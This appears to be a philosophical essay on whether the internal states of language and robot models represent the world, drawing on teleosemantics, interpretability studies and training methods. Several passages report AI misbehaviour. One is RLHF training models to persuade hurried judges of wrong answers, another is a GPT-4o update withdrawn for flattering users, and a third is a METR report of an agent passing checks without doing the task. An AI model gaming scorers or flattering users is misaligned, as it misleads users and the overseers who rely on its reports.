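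Neel Nanda and colleagues found later in 2023 that the network uses a simpler code than the original probes were designed to read. It distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, instead of black from white. This suits the task, because the network has to predict both players' moves and the same rules apply to both. With this labelling, a probe can read the board using only weighted sums of activations, and researchers can change the network's predictions just by adding a vector to the activations.

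The case that the states tracking the discs have a function is fairly strong. These states improve the network's predictions, and the interventions show how. That improvement largely explains why the network has them.

The board is less clearly distal. In the mug test, the same image can come from a mug or a photograph, but in Othello the moves completely determine the board, so the same input always corresponds to the same board. One could therefore say that the network's states represent a complicated property of the list of moves, and nothing in the training would be evidence against this.

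Li and colleagues also edited the activations to match boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the predictions fitted those boards just as well. This gives some reason to think that the state represents the board rather than the moves, since the rest of the network seems to treat it as a layout of discs. However, impossible boards never came up in training, so they can't have helped to give the state its function.

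No rule connects ordinary text to what it describes, whereas Othello's rules determine the board from the moves. Somebody can write "the mug is on the shelf" whether or not it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider their argument about text prediction most plausible in formally constrained domains.

### Predicting well without the expected model

A network can predict well without tracking what a person would expect it to track. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

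This is evidence about whether networks represent laws, more than about whether they represent objects. A network could track where a planet is without tracking the force on it, just as people caught balls long before anyone had a theory of gravity. But this network predicted orbits well without representing what causes them, so good predictions don't guarantee that a network represents the causes of what it predicts.

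Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello bear more directly on detection. They took trained networks and trained them further to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This is what we would expect if training had selected only for distinctions that affect the next token. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so confusing them doesn't make that prediction worse. It may make predictions worse a few moves later, which is presumably why training doesn't erase the difference altogether.

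The two Othello studies can both be right. Li and colleagues asked whether a network contained information about the board and used it for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues asked which distinctions a network relies on when it learns a new task from limited data. A network might contain an accurate representation of the board and still rely on coarser distinctions when it learns a new task.

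Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models' states may be partly or fully "alien" because these models have unusual training histories. A mild example would be a state that groups boards by the moves they allow. People have no everyday concept for that grouping, and the state wouldn't represent a next word or the full position of the discs.

### Facts about words or facts about things

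Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reaches a more modest conclusion about text prediction. A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word inside a network. Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm that produces embeddings, and argues that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this analysis, the embedding of "mug" describes the contexts of the word "mug" rather than mugs themselves.

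Mallory classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that describe and direct at the same time. A beaver's tail splash, for example, indicates danger and gets other beavers to dive. An embedding would presumably describe a word's contexts and direct the network towards certain predictions.

Mallory also argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". If Mallory is right, the shift corresponds to a regular difference between the contexts in which these words appear, and the vectors need not represent actual monarchs.

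This is hard to dispute for a simple algorithm that only has to learn which words occur near each other. It may not be true of the deeper states of a large language model, which combine everything in the text so far. In Othello-GPT, the embedding of the move "F5" might well describe only where F5 tends to occur in games, while deeper states track the board position, which no single move describes.

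Williams considers whether a language model's states could represent things by sharing their structure, as a map does. Many such similarities in structure exist. For example, a 2021 study found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in language models. Williams argues that this doesn't show that the models represent colours, because the patterns in how people use colour words also mirror the colours, and the models may be using only those patterns.

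To rule this out, he asks whether the rest of the network responds to the structure, and whether the model succeeds *because* the structure matches the world. In a study he discusses, a language model added a particular vector to its activations when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China" or "Somalia", the output tended to become "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the study suggests that the model does respond to some relations between its vectors.

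The harder question is what counts as success for the model. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard, and most people still write "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to give the most likely next word. Williams settles the matter by looking at training, as Shea would. The prediction loss compares the model's output with the recorded word, so it doesn't measure whether the most likely continuation is true. Williams still considers it a live empirical possibility that text-only models can represent the world, but the obstacle he describes is serious for any model trained only to predict.

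### Answers that people prefer

Most chatbots go through a further stage that Coelho Mollo and Millière call preference tuning. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

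A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. For each comparison, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

where x is the question, y₊ is the answer the judge preferred and y₋ the one the judge rejected. π gives an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ its probability before this stage began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start the two models are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β at 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.41.

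Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine using this method with judges who choose between answers on accuracy alone. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model give accurate answers. In their view, those states persist because they carry information about the world, and the standard of success is no longer purely linguistic. This is their main argument that a language model without a camera or body can represent things outside language.

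The Kraków example shows both the strength of the argument and its weakness. If the judges know that the capital has moved, they prefer "Kraków", and training changes the model accordingly. So a fact about Poland can affect the model's parameters even if almost everything written about Poland gives Warsaw as the capital. But if the judges don't know about the move, they prefer "Warsaw", and training follows that preference because the formula contains the judges' choice, not the location of the capital.

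*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a reply presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues from selection history that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations "toward human beliefs". Before fine-tuning, it says, the model's features represent only which words occur together. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. He adds that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals that had to feed and flee, and loses that credibility when the only standard is whether the language is adequate. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that people can easily distort the truths they pass on to a model.

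Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that a model's states depend on people for their meaning. In discussing testimony, they separate the question of how the states come to have meaning from the question of whether they have it, and hold that dependence on people is relevant only to the first. Animal training gives this view some support. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because a trainer rewards it for doing so, but it would be odd to conclude that the dog detects only the trainer's judgements about kerbs and not the kerbs themselves.

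But animals can also learn to track the trainer. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to tiny movements that people made as he reached the right number. His owner believed he was rewarding correct arithmetic, but the training had selected for responding to these movements.

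A text-only model can't see its judges, so it can track their beliefs only by learning which kinds of answer they tend to accept. Whether this earns it more reward depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Suppose judges prefer the accurate answer in 90 comparisons out of 100. If the other ten are random slips, they can't be predicted from the questions, and no model can do better than one that always answers accurately. If all ten involve a popular misconception, a model can win every comparison by repeating the misconception whenever that subject comes up. Training therefore favours the judges' beliefs over the facts only when their mistakes are systematic, as people's mistakes about the world often are.

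### When approval and correctness come apart

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested RLHF in cases where judges have trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones. They used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made people more likely to approve of the models' answers but did not make the answers correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

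The training signal in this experiment evidently depended on how convincing an answer was to someone in a hurry. The models may still have had states that tracked the passages, since a writer who defends a false answer with selective quotations has to know what the passage contains. The experiment shows that the reward did little to select for correctness, but this does not change the functions that the models' states had acquired earlier.

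A similar problem occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users seldom look anything up before rating a reply, so this reward depends mostly on how they felt about it.

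Judges who have time, expertise and reference books produce a much better signal. If a judge checks a claim about a museum's opening hours by phoning the museum, the reward depends on the museum. So "human feedback" covers more than one kind of training history. The more judges find out how things are, the stronger the argument from preference tuning and the weaker the reply from human beliefs.

On the least favourable reading, fine-tuned states represent what people believe. Even then, they can represent something other than text, unless those beliefs count only as further text. A judge's belief is part of the world, in the judge's head, and the model never receives it as input.

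### Answers that a program checks

For some tasks developers can leave the judge out. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach widely known. DeepSeek trained its precursor, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. A program compared each mathematical answer with a stored one, or ran the model's code on test cases. (There was also a small reward for laying out the answer in the required format.)

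The model writes a group of answers to each question, and answer i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable. Over the course of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

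This reward doesn't depend on how convincing an answer looks. A program that would have fooled one of Wen and colleagues' hurried judges gets no reward if it fails the tests. Checked rewards therefore avoid the main objection to preference tuning, but they don't obviously connect the model to mugs.

When a model is asked what four mugs cost at £3 each, the reward depends on whether it answers 12, not on any actual mugs. The mug test doesn't apply to arithmetic, because the right answer can't change while the question stays the same. Under Neander's theory, it is also hard to identify anything for the model's states to detect, since the number twelve doesn't cause anything. A state might well have the function of keeping a running total, but that is quite different from detecting an object.

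When a model is trained to write code, the reward depends on what happens when a computer runs the program. For example, the task might be to sort a list, with no repeated numbers in any of the tests. A program that sorts the list but deletes repeats gets full reward. If somebody adds a test with a repeat, the same program fails, although the model's input hasn't changed. The reward therefore depends on the tests and how the program behaves on them, which are outside the input. In the simplest set-up, the model receives no test results before it finishes its answer, so its states can only anticipate what the program will do, not respond to it as it runs.

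### Files, websites and services

Models that use tools receive results while they work. A model might write a command that lists the files in a folder, read the list, open one of the files and edit it. After the last step, a program checks whether the right file has the right contents. Such a model is in much the same position as the agent with the two cupboards.

Suppose a model has to book a meeting in a free hour, either ten or eleven o'clock. The request is the same in both cases, but the reward for booking ten is 1 if that hour is free and 0 if it isn't, so the answer in the mug test is yes. Training on the outcome therefore favours checking the calendar before booking and keeping track of which hour is free.

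The calendar is distal for the same reason that a mug in a simulator is. The model can get information about it in several ways, such as opening the day's page, searching for a name or getting an error message when it tries to book. These are something like the variety of routes that Dretske wanted, although the information always arrives as text.

Tool use also shows that something can be distal without being outside language. A text file is made of words, but until the model opens it, it is as far beyond the model's input as a mug in a closed cupboard. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states can be about something outside language, and a text file would be a weak example of that. Whether a server is running or a disk is full would be a better one, because the model reads about these conditions in words but the conditions aren't made of words.

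What a model's states have the function of detecting depends on what the reward checks. If the program checks only the calendar, training selects for states that track calendar entries, whether or not anyone attends the meeting. Similarly, a model that practises on a copy of an online shop can learn to track stock levels and orders in a database, but not deliveries, because no parcels arrive. To select for states that track deliveries, the reward would have to depend on whether the parcel arrived, and a customer's complaint about a missing parcel might provide such a reward.

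Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in systems like these belongs to the language model, a planning module, the whole assembly of model and tools, or a loop that extends over time. Training history partly answers this. If only the language model's parameters changed in response to the outcome, then only its states gained a function directly. But suppose such rewards taught the model to write "ten o'clock is free" in a file and read it again later. On Papineau's theory, this note can represent the free hour even though it is outside the network, because a later step uses it to book the right hour.

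### Satisfying the scorer

A program that checks the outcome can be wrong about it, and models sometimes produce output that passes the check without doing the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported such behaviour in a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

It seems too strong to conclude from this that such models track only the score. The scorer is itself distal, and getting round a check may require the agent to distinguish what the scorer accepts from what the task requires, which it can do only if it has some information about each. Behaviour in an evaluation is also only indirect evidence of what earned reward during training, and developers rarely publish enough about those rewards to settle the matter.

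If similar shortcuts earned reward in training, we can't assume that a state has the function of tracking, say, whether the software works. The pressure plate and the brick raised the same problem, but an agent with access to a computer may be able to find the shortcut itself.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to avoid such problems by ignoring training history. It argues that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. An internal state's function is what it contributes to that use. On this view, an agent deployed to fix software would be malfunctioning if it got a high score without fixing the software, even if its training had rewarded it for doing so.

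Engineers don't know what most of a network's internal states do, so one objection is that they can't intend anything for those states. The proposal's reply is an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that survived in the sea, and the minerals plausibly have the function of helping it survive there.

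The proposal fits the way many researchers talk about networks, since they usually want to explain how a model does the job people currently give it. A considerable drawback is that content would change when users found a new purpose for a model, even if nothing inside the model had changed. Butlin would call many of these purposes expedient functions. If people used both a text-only model and a model rewarded for checking the calendar to book meetings, both would also have the function of tracking free hours, although only the second model's rewards had ever depended on which hours were free.

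## Systems with more than one training history

The calendar-checking model had at least two training histories, because it learned to predict text before any reward depended on which hours were free. Most current systems have several. The robot model π0, for example, began as a language model trained on text. Developers then trained it on images with text, and finally on recordings of robots at work. A historical theory therefore has to specify which part of a state's past determines what the state has the function of detecting.

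### A mug state in three stages of training

Suppose a network develops a state, m, while it learns to predict text. When a passage is about a mug, m rises and makes words like "coffee" and "handle" more probable. Developers then connect a vision encoder and train the network on captioned images, and m comes to rise for pictures of mugs too. Finally, the network learns from a robot's attempts to pick things up, and m helps guide the gripper. After training, m rises when the robot passes a poster of a mug.

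Whether m is wrong depends on which training history determines its function. If only the text stage counts, then on Butlin's view m has the function of tracking words, and nothing about the poster makes it right or wrong. If the caption stage counts, m is probably right, since people who photograph such a poster may well caption the photo "mug". If the robot stage counts, m is wrong, provided that the robot had earlier grasped at pictures and received no reward.

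A system's earliest training history doesn't always determine the functions of its states. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their wings are now for swimming, so being unable to fly doesn't make the wings defective. The earliest history determines a state's function only when no later stage affected that state, as with SayCan's planner, whose parameters stayed fixed while the robot worked.

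A more plausible rule is that a state's function depends on the most recent training that kept the state in place. Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a similar rule for biology in 1994, arguing that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that explains why the trait is still there. On the training rule, if robot training kept m in place, m has the function of detecting mugs that the robot can grasp.

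It can be hard to tell whether training kept a state or failed to remove it. Gradient descent leaves a weight alone when a small change to it would not affect the loss. This happens both when the weight is already as useful as it can be and when nothing uses it. Many training programs shrink every weight a little at each step, so a weight keeps its strength only if the gradient restores it, but this can be too slow to matter. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an unused weight has about 90 per cent of its strength after 10,000 steps and 37 per cent after 100,000. So m could survive a short period of robot training as a leftover. Researchers could check by switching m off at various points in robot training. If the loss rises, the network is using m for the robot's task.

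Several training histories can also maintain a state together, much as selection favours feathers both for keeping a bird warm and for helping it fly. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that recent robot models train on combinations of images, language and recorded movements, so m might go on helping with captions while it helps with grasping. A feather can have two functions without contradiction, but m would seem to be both right and wrong about the poster. Papineau could avoid this by assigning content separately for each consumer, so that m would mean "mug or picture of a mug" for the part that writes captions and "mug within reach" for the part that moves the arm.

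Another approach is to look for the single content that best explains m's success in both kinds of training. Suppose the mugs in the robot data always stood to the left of the sink.

| What m might detect | Would this help with captions? | Would this help the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| A mug | Yes | Yes |
| A mug or a picture of one | Yes | Less, because grasping at pictures fails |
| Whatever stands left of the sink | No, because photographed mugs stand anywhere | Yes |

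"A mug" is the only candidate that does well in both columns, although neither training history alone would have singled it out. The case for saying that a network detects mugs may therefore be stronger if it had both kinds of training than if it learned only from this robot. But that holds only if both kinds helped to maintain m. If the robot data alone maintained it, m may have shifted towards tracking the place by the sink.

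### How much later training changes

Experiments can partly test these possibilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) compared π0 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it came from. Each neuron studied adds a fixed vector to the network's running state, scaled by the neuron's activity, and researchers can calculate which tokens that vector makes more probable. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and checked whether at least four of the 30 tokens each neuron promoted most had something in common.

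They found such patterns at similar rates in both models. Many were patterns of meaning, although in robot training the model was trained only to produce actions. They report that this training rewired less than 25 per cent of the neurons for predicting actions. Because they compared rates in random samples, their result doesn't show that any particular neuron kept its old pattern. One neuron could have lost its pattern for mugs while a different pattern emerged in another.

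A second experiment suggests that at least some of the surviving patterns are not just leftovers from earlier training. In the robot model OpenVLA, Häon and colleagues artificially increased the activity of neurons that favour words related to speed. The arm moved about 28 per cent farther on average with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones, though the effect varied widely between settings. So the part of the network that chooses movements responds to states whose meanings date from before the network was trained to control a robot.

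If m is like these neurons, it keeps its old pattern and gains a new consumer. The latest-history rule requires this, but it isn't quite enough, because the researchers forced the neurons to be active, and a network can respond to a forced signal that it rarely relied on in training.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, studied later training in language models. They trained copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to reproduce a teacher model's written solutions, and the other earned rewards for correct final answers. The researchers then used a crosscoder, a small extra network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has one vector for the original model, w₀, and one for the trained model, w₁. The score

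‖w₁‖ / (‖w₀‖ + ‖w₁‖)

compares their lengths. It is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally, close to 1 for one that training added, and close to 0 for one that training removed. If the vectors have lengths 1 and 3, the score is 0.75.

Most features scored around 0.5 after either kind of training. Copying the teacher's solutions also added many new features and removed a noticeable number of old ones, whereas training with reward produced few scores near either extreme. Some of the new features may be artefacts. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that a common sparsity penalty can make shared features look as if they belong to one model, and Shi and colleagues used a penalty of this kind. But they used it for both kinds of training, so it is less likely to explain why the results differed.

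The rewarded models also improved on questions unrelated to mathematics. Shi and colleagues searched for features that were more active in the rewarded model than in the original on questions that only the rewarded model got right. In one model, 50 such features appeared in all five sets of questions, and in another, 16 did. Switching these features off made the rewarded models fail between 14 and 46 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the set. Amplifying them in the original models made those models answer between 12.5 and 56 per cent correctly.

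So reward seems to have strengthened features that the original models already had. Learning from text explains why those features exist, and reward explains why they are now so active. This is a fairly ordinary kind of selection, since natural selection also works mostly by modifying what is already there. The features can reasonably be said to have gained a function from the reward, although they affect answers on many topics and don't appear to detect anything as specific as a mug.

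### Different histories for different parts

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that AI systems may need a "more modular metasemantics", an account on which different components get their content from different histories and roles. Robot models with a separate action expert are an obvious case. In π0, the vision-language part has had extensive training on text and images, while the action expert learned only from robot data.

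Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested what each part of π0.5, a later model in the series, contributes. They ran the model on simulated tasks with an empty instruction, then repeated the tasks while copying in activations recorded from its vision-language part when the model had the right instruction. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, out of 50 for each group of tasks.

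| | Tasks that differ in goal | Tasks that differ in object | Tasks that differ in layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| Empty instruction | 6 | 22 | 62 |
| Empty instruction, with copied activations | 80 | 70 | 78 |

An empty instruction lowered performance most in the first group, because the scenes there don't show which goal the robot should pursue. The copied activations restored most of the lost performance, so the vision-language part evidently carries information about what to do, and the rest of the network uses it.

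The action expert behaved differently. Grant and colleagues recorded its activations during one task and copied them back in while the model was given a different scene and instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task. They ran a similar test with a physical arm, after shifting the original target block by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 attempts, the arm closed its gripper on empty air or the wrong block, then opened it at the recorded release position.

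Grant and colleagues conclude that such activations specify a path to fixed coordinates rather than a task like picking up a cup. This is probably right, but the simulated recordings came from two layers close to the output, where copying activations is similar to replaying the motor commands, and one wouldn't expect replayed commands to make a robot search for a block. The effect was also weak in two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, whose movements resembled the recorded task only slightly more often than the new one (52 and 57 per cent, excluding near ties).

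The two parts of π0.5 could therefore differ in what they represent. A state in the vision-language part might have the function of detecting a mug, while one in the action expert might have the function of directing the gripper to a certain place. This would explain how a robot can contain a decent mug detector and still miss a mug that somebody has moved. To find out whether the robot has such a detector, researchers would have to test the mug state itself with the mug in unusual places. Grant and colleagues point out that objects and their usual locations go together in the training data, so changing a single feature can't show whether it tracks the object or the location.

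### Whether a marginal stage can make the difference

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to giving later training so much importance. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content. Learning to predict text usually takes most of the computing, time and money. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 could already hold a conversation, and it set records on many language tasks, even against earlier fine-tuned models. People ask whether these models mean anything because of this performance, so Grindrod expects the answer to depend on whatever produced it.

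He doesn't think text prediction supplies the content either, since a network trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing would presumably predict that language just as well. He concludes that language models are not sources of the kind of content mental states have. He still thinks their sentences are meaningful, because the words come from a language people already share.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that contributing to performance differs from contributing to function. They appeal to preference training to explain where a standard of correctness comes from, not why the models are impressive. They say that many simple organisms have internal states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive output without having any such states.

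The reply seems right about the size of a training stage. Suppose the robot stage is one per cent of a network's training, but the only stage in which a mug and a poster of a mug led to different results. The network could only have learned that difference in the robot stage, however short it was. Grindrod's claim about performance is also dated. Training with rewards raised the score of one of Shi and colleagues' models from 26 to 77 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and Coelho Mollo and Millière write in their post that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

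A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. A selected-effects function has to explain why a state is there, so if text prediction built m and later training barely changed it, later training explains little about m. A defender has to say that later training explains something else about m, such as why it is as active as it is or why the gripper now depends on it. Shi and colleagues' results make that plausible for some features, but a defender has to show it for each state and can't assume it for a whole model just because the model was fine-tuned.

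### Duplicates with the wrong history

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider two cases that separate a model's parameters from its past. The first is Swamp LLM, a language-model version of Swampman. It is a new network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states represent nothing, because these states have no causal link to the things its sentences seem to be about, and nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures.

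When a developer copies a file of trained parameters, the copy plausibly keeps the functions of the original, because training produced the values it contains.

In the second case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model learns only to predict text but by chance ends up with the same parameters as a model that also went through preference training. The lucky model does have a training history, so if text prediction can sometimes give states functions that involve the world, it has those functions. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that it lacks any content that the other model gained from preference training.

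A lucky twin of the mug network could have been through only the text and caption stages, yet have exactly the same parameters as the network that also learned from the robot. In the same robot body, it would reach for the same mugs and respond in the same way to the poster. Yet on the latest-history rule, m would be mistaken about the poster in one robot and probably correct in the other. Someone who wants content to explain what a robot does may find this hard to accept, because the two robots behave identically despite the difference in content.

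Coincidences on this scale will never happen, but a milder version of the problem probably does. If m guides the gripper well from the first attempt, robot training may leave its parameters almost unchanged. The latest-history rule then implies that m gained a function without changing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something similar, since they say even brief fine-tuning would begin to give Swamp LLM's states functions. Biology has a precedent, since selection can keep a trait the same for millions of years by removing variants. Training can do this too, when one batch of examples pushes a weight away from a useful value and later batches push it back.

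### Functions from present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* avoids choosing between training histories by giving up the idea that history fixes content. It appeals instead to deployment functions, which depend on what people use a system for. The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *programme draft* lists it as a talk by Iwan Williams on 2 July 2026. In his earlier paper on structural correspondences, Williams used training to determine what counts as success for a language model.

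Williams changes approach mainly because AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for their own purposes. He compares his account with an older one, on which a part's function is simply its causal role in the system. On the older account, a part that stops playing its role just has a new one. On Williams's account, it is malfunctioning, because the system is supposed to do something and the part has stopped helping. His account can therefore make sense of misrepresentation, as historical theories can. He argues that it also serves researchers better than those theories, because people who study the inside of networks usually want to predict failures, fix bad behaviour and build more useful models.

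On this account, if people use the robot to fetch mugs, and m contributes by indicating where a mug is, then m has the function of indicating mugs and misrepresents the poster, whichever stage of training produced or kept m. The lucky twin's m would have the same function once people used the twin in the same way, and so would the corresponding state in a Swamp LLM. Even SayCan's frozen planner could have states with the function of representing mugs, because people use the whole robot to fetch things.

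As a result, differences in training no longer determine what a state has the function of detecting. Captions, demonstrations and physical success are different ways to produce components that do the same job more or less well. If people are using CLIP to identify objects, it makes an error when it classifies an apple with an "iPod" label as an iPod, even though its training encouraged that answer.

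Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a network's states can be about the world without getting their meaning from human interpreters. Appealing to deployment functions will not satisfy anyone who asks this, because those functions depend on human intentions by definition. Williams could answer that he is asking a different question, about which contents researchers should attribute to a system people have built for a purpose.

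On his account, content depends on how a system is used, so exact copies with the same training can differ in content. If a company used a copy of the network to caption photographs of shop windows, where a poster of a mug counts as a mug, m would have a different function there than in the robot. His account therefore distinguishes between identically behaving systems by their users, whereas historical theories do so by their pasts.

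Present use does not obviously solve the distality problem either. People want the robot to fetch mugs, so the whole system clearly has a distal function, but we can still describe m's contribution to that function as "indicating mugs" or as "indicating certain pixel arrays".

Williams's claim about what researchers need is also open to question. If somebody used the CoinRun agent to collect coins, his account could count its running past a visible coin as a failure. But to predict that failure, researchers would have to know that the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training. Williams can accept this and treat the training record as evidence about how a component will behave, while denying that it determines what the component represents.
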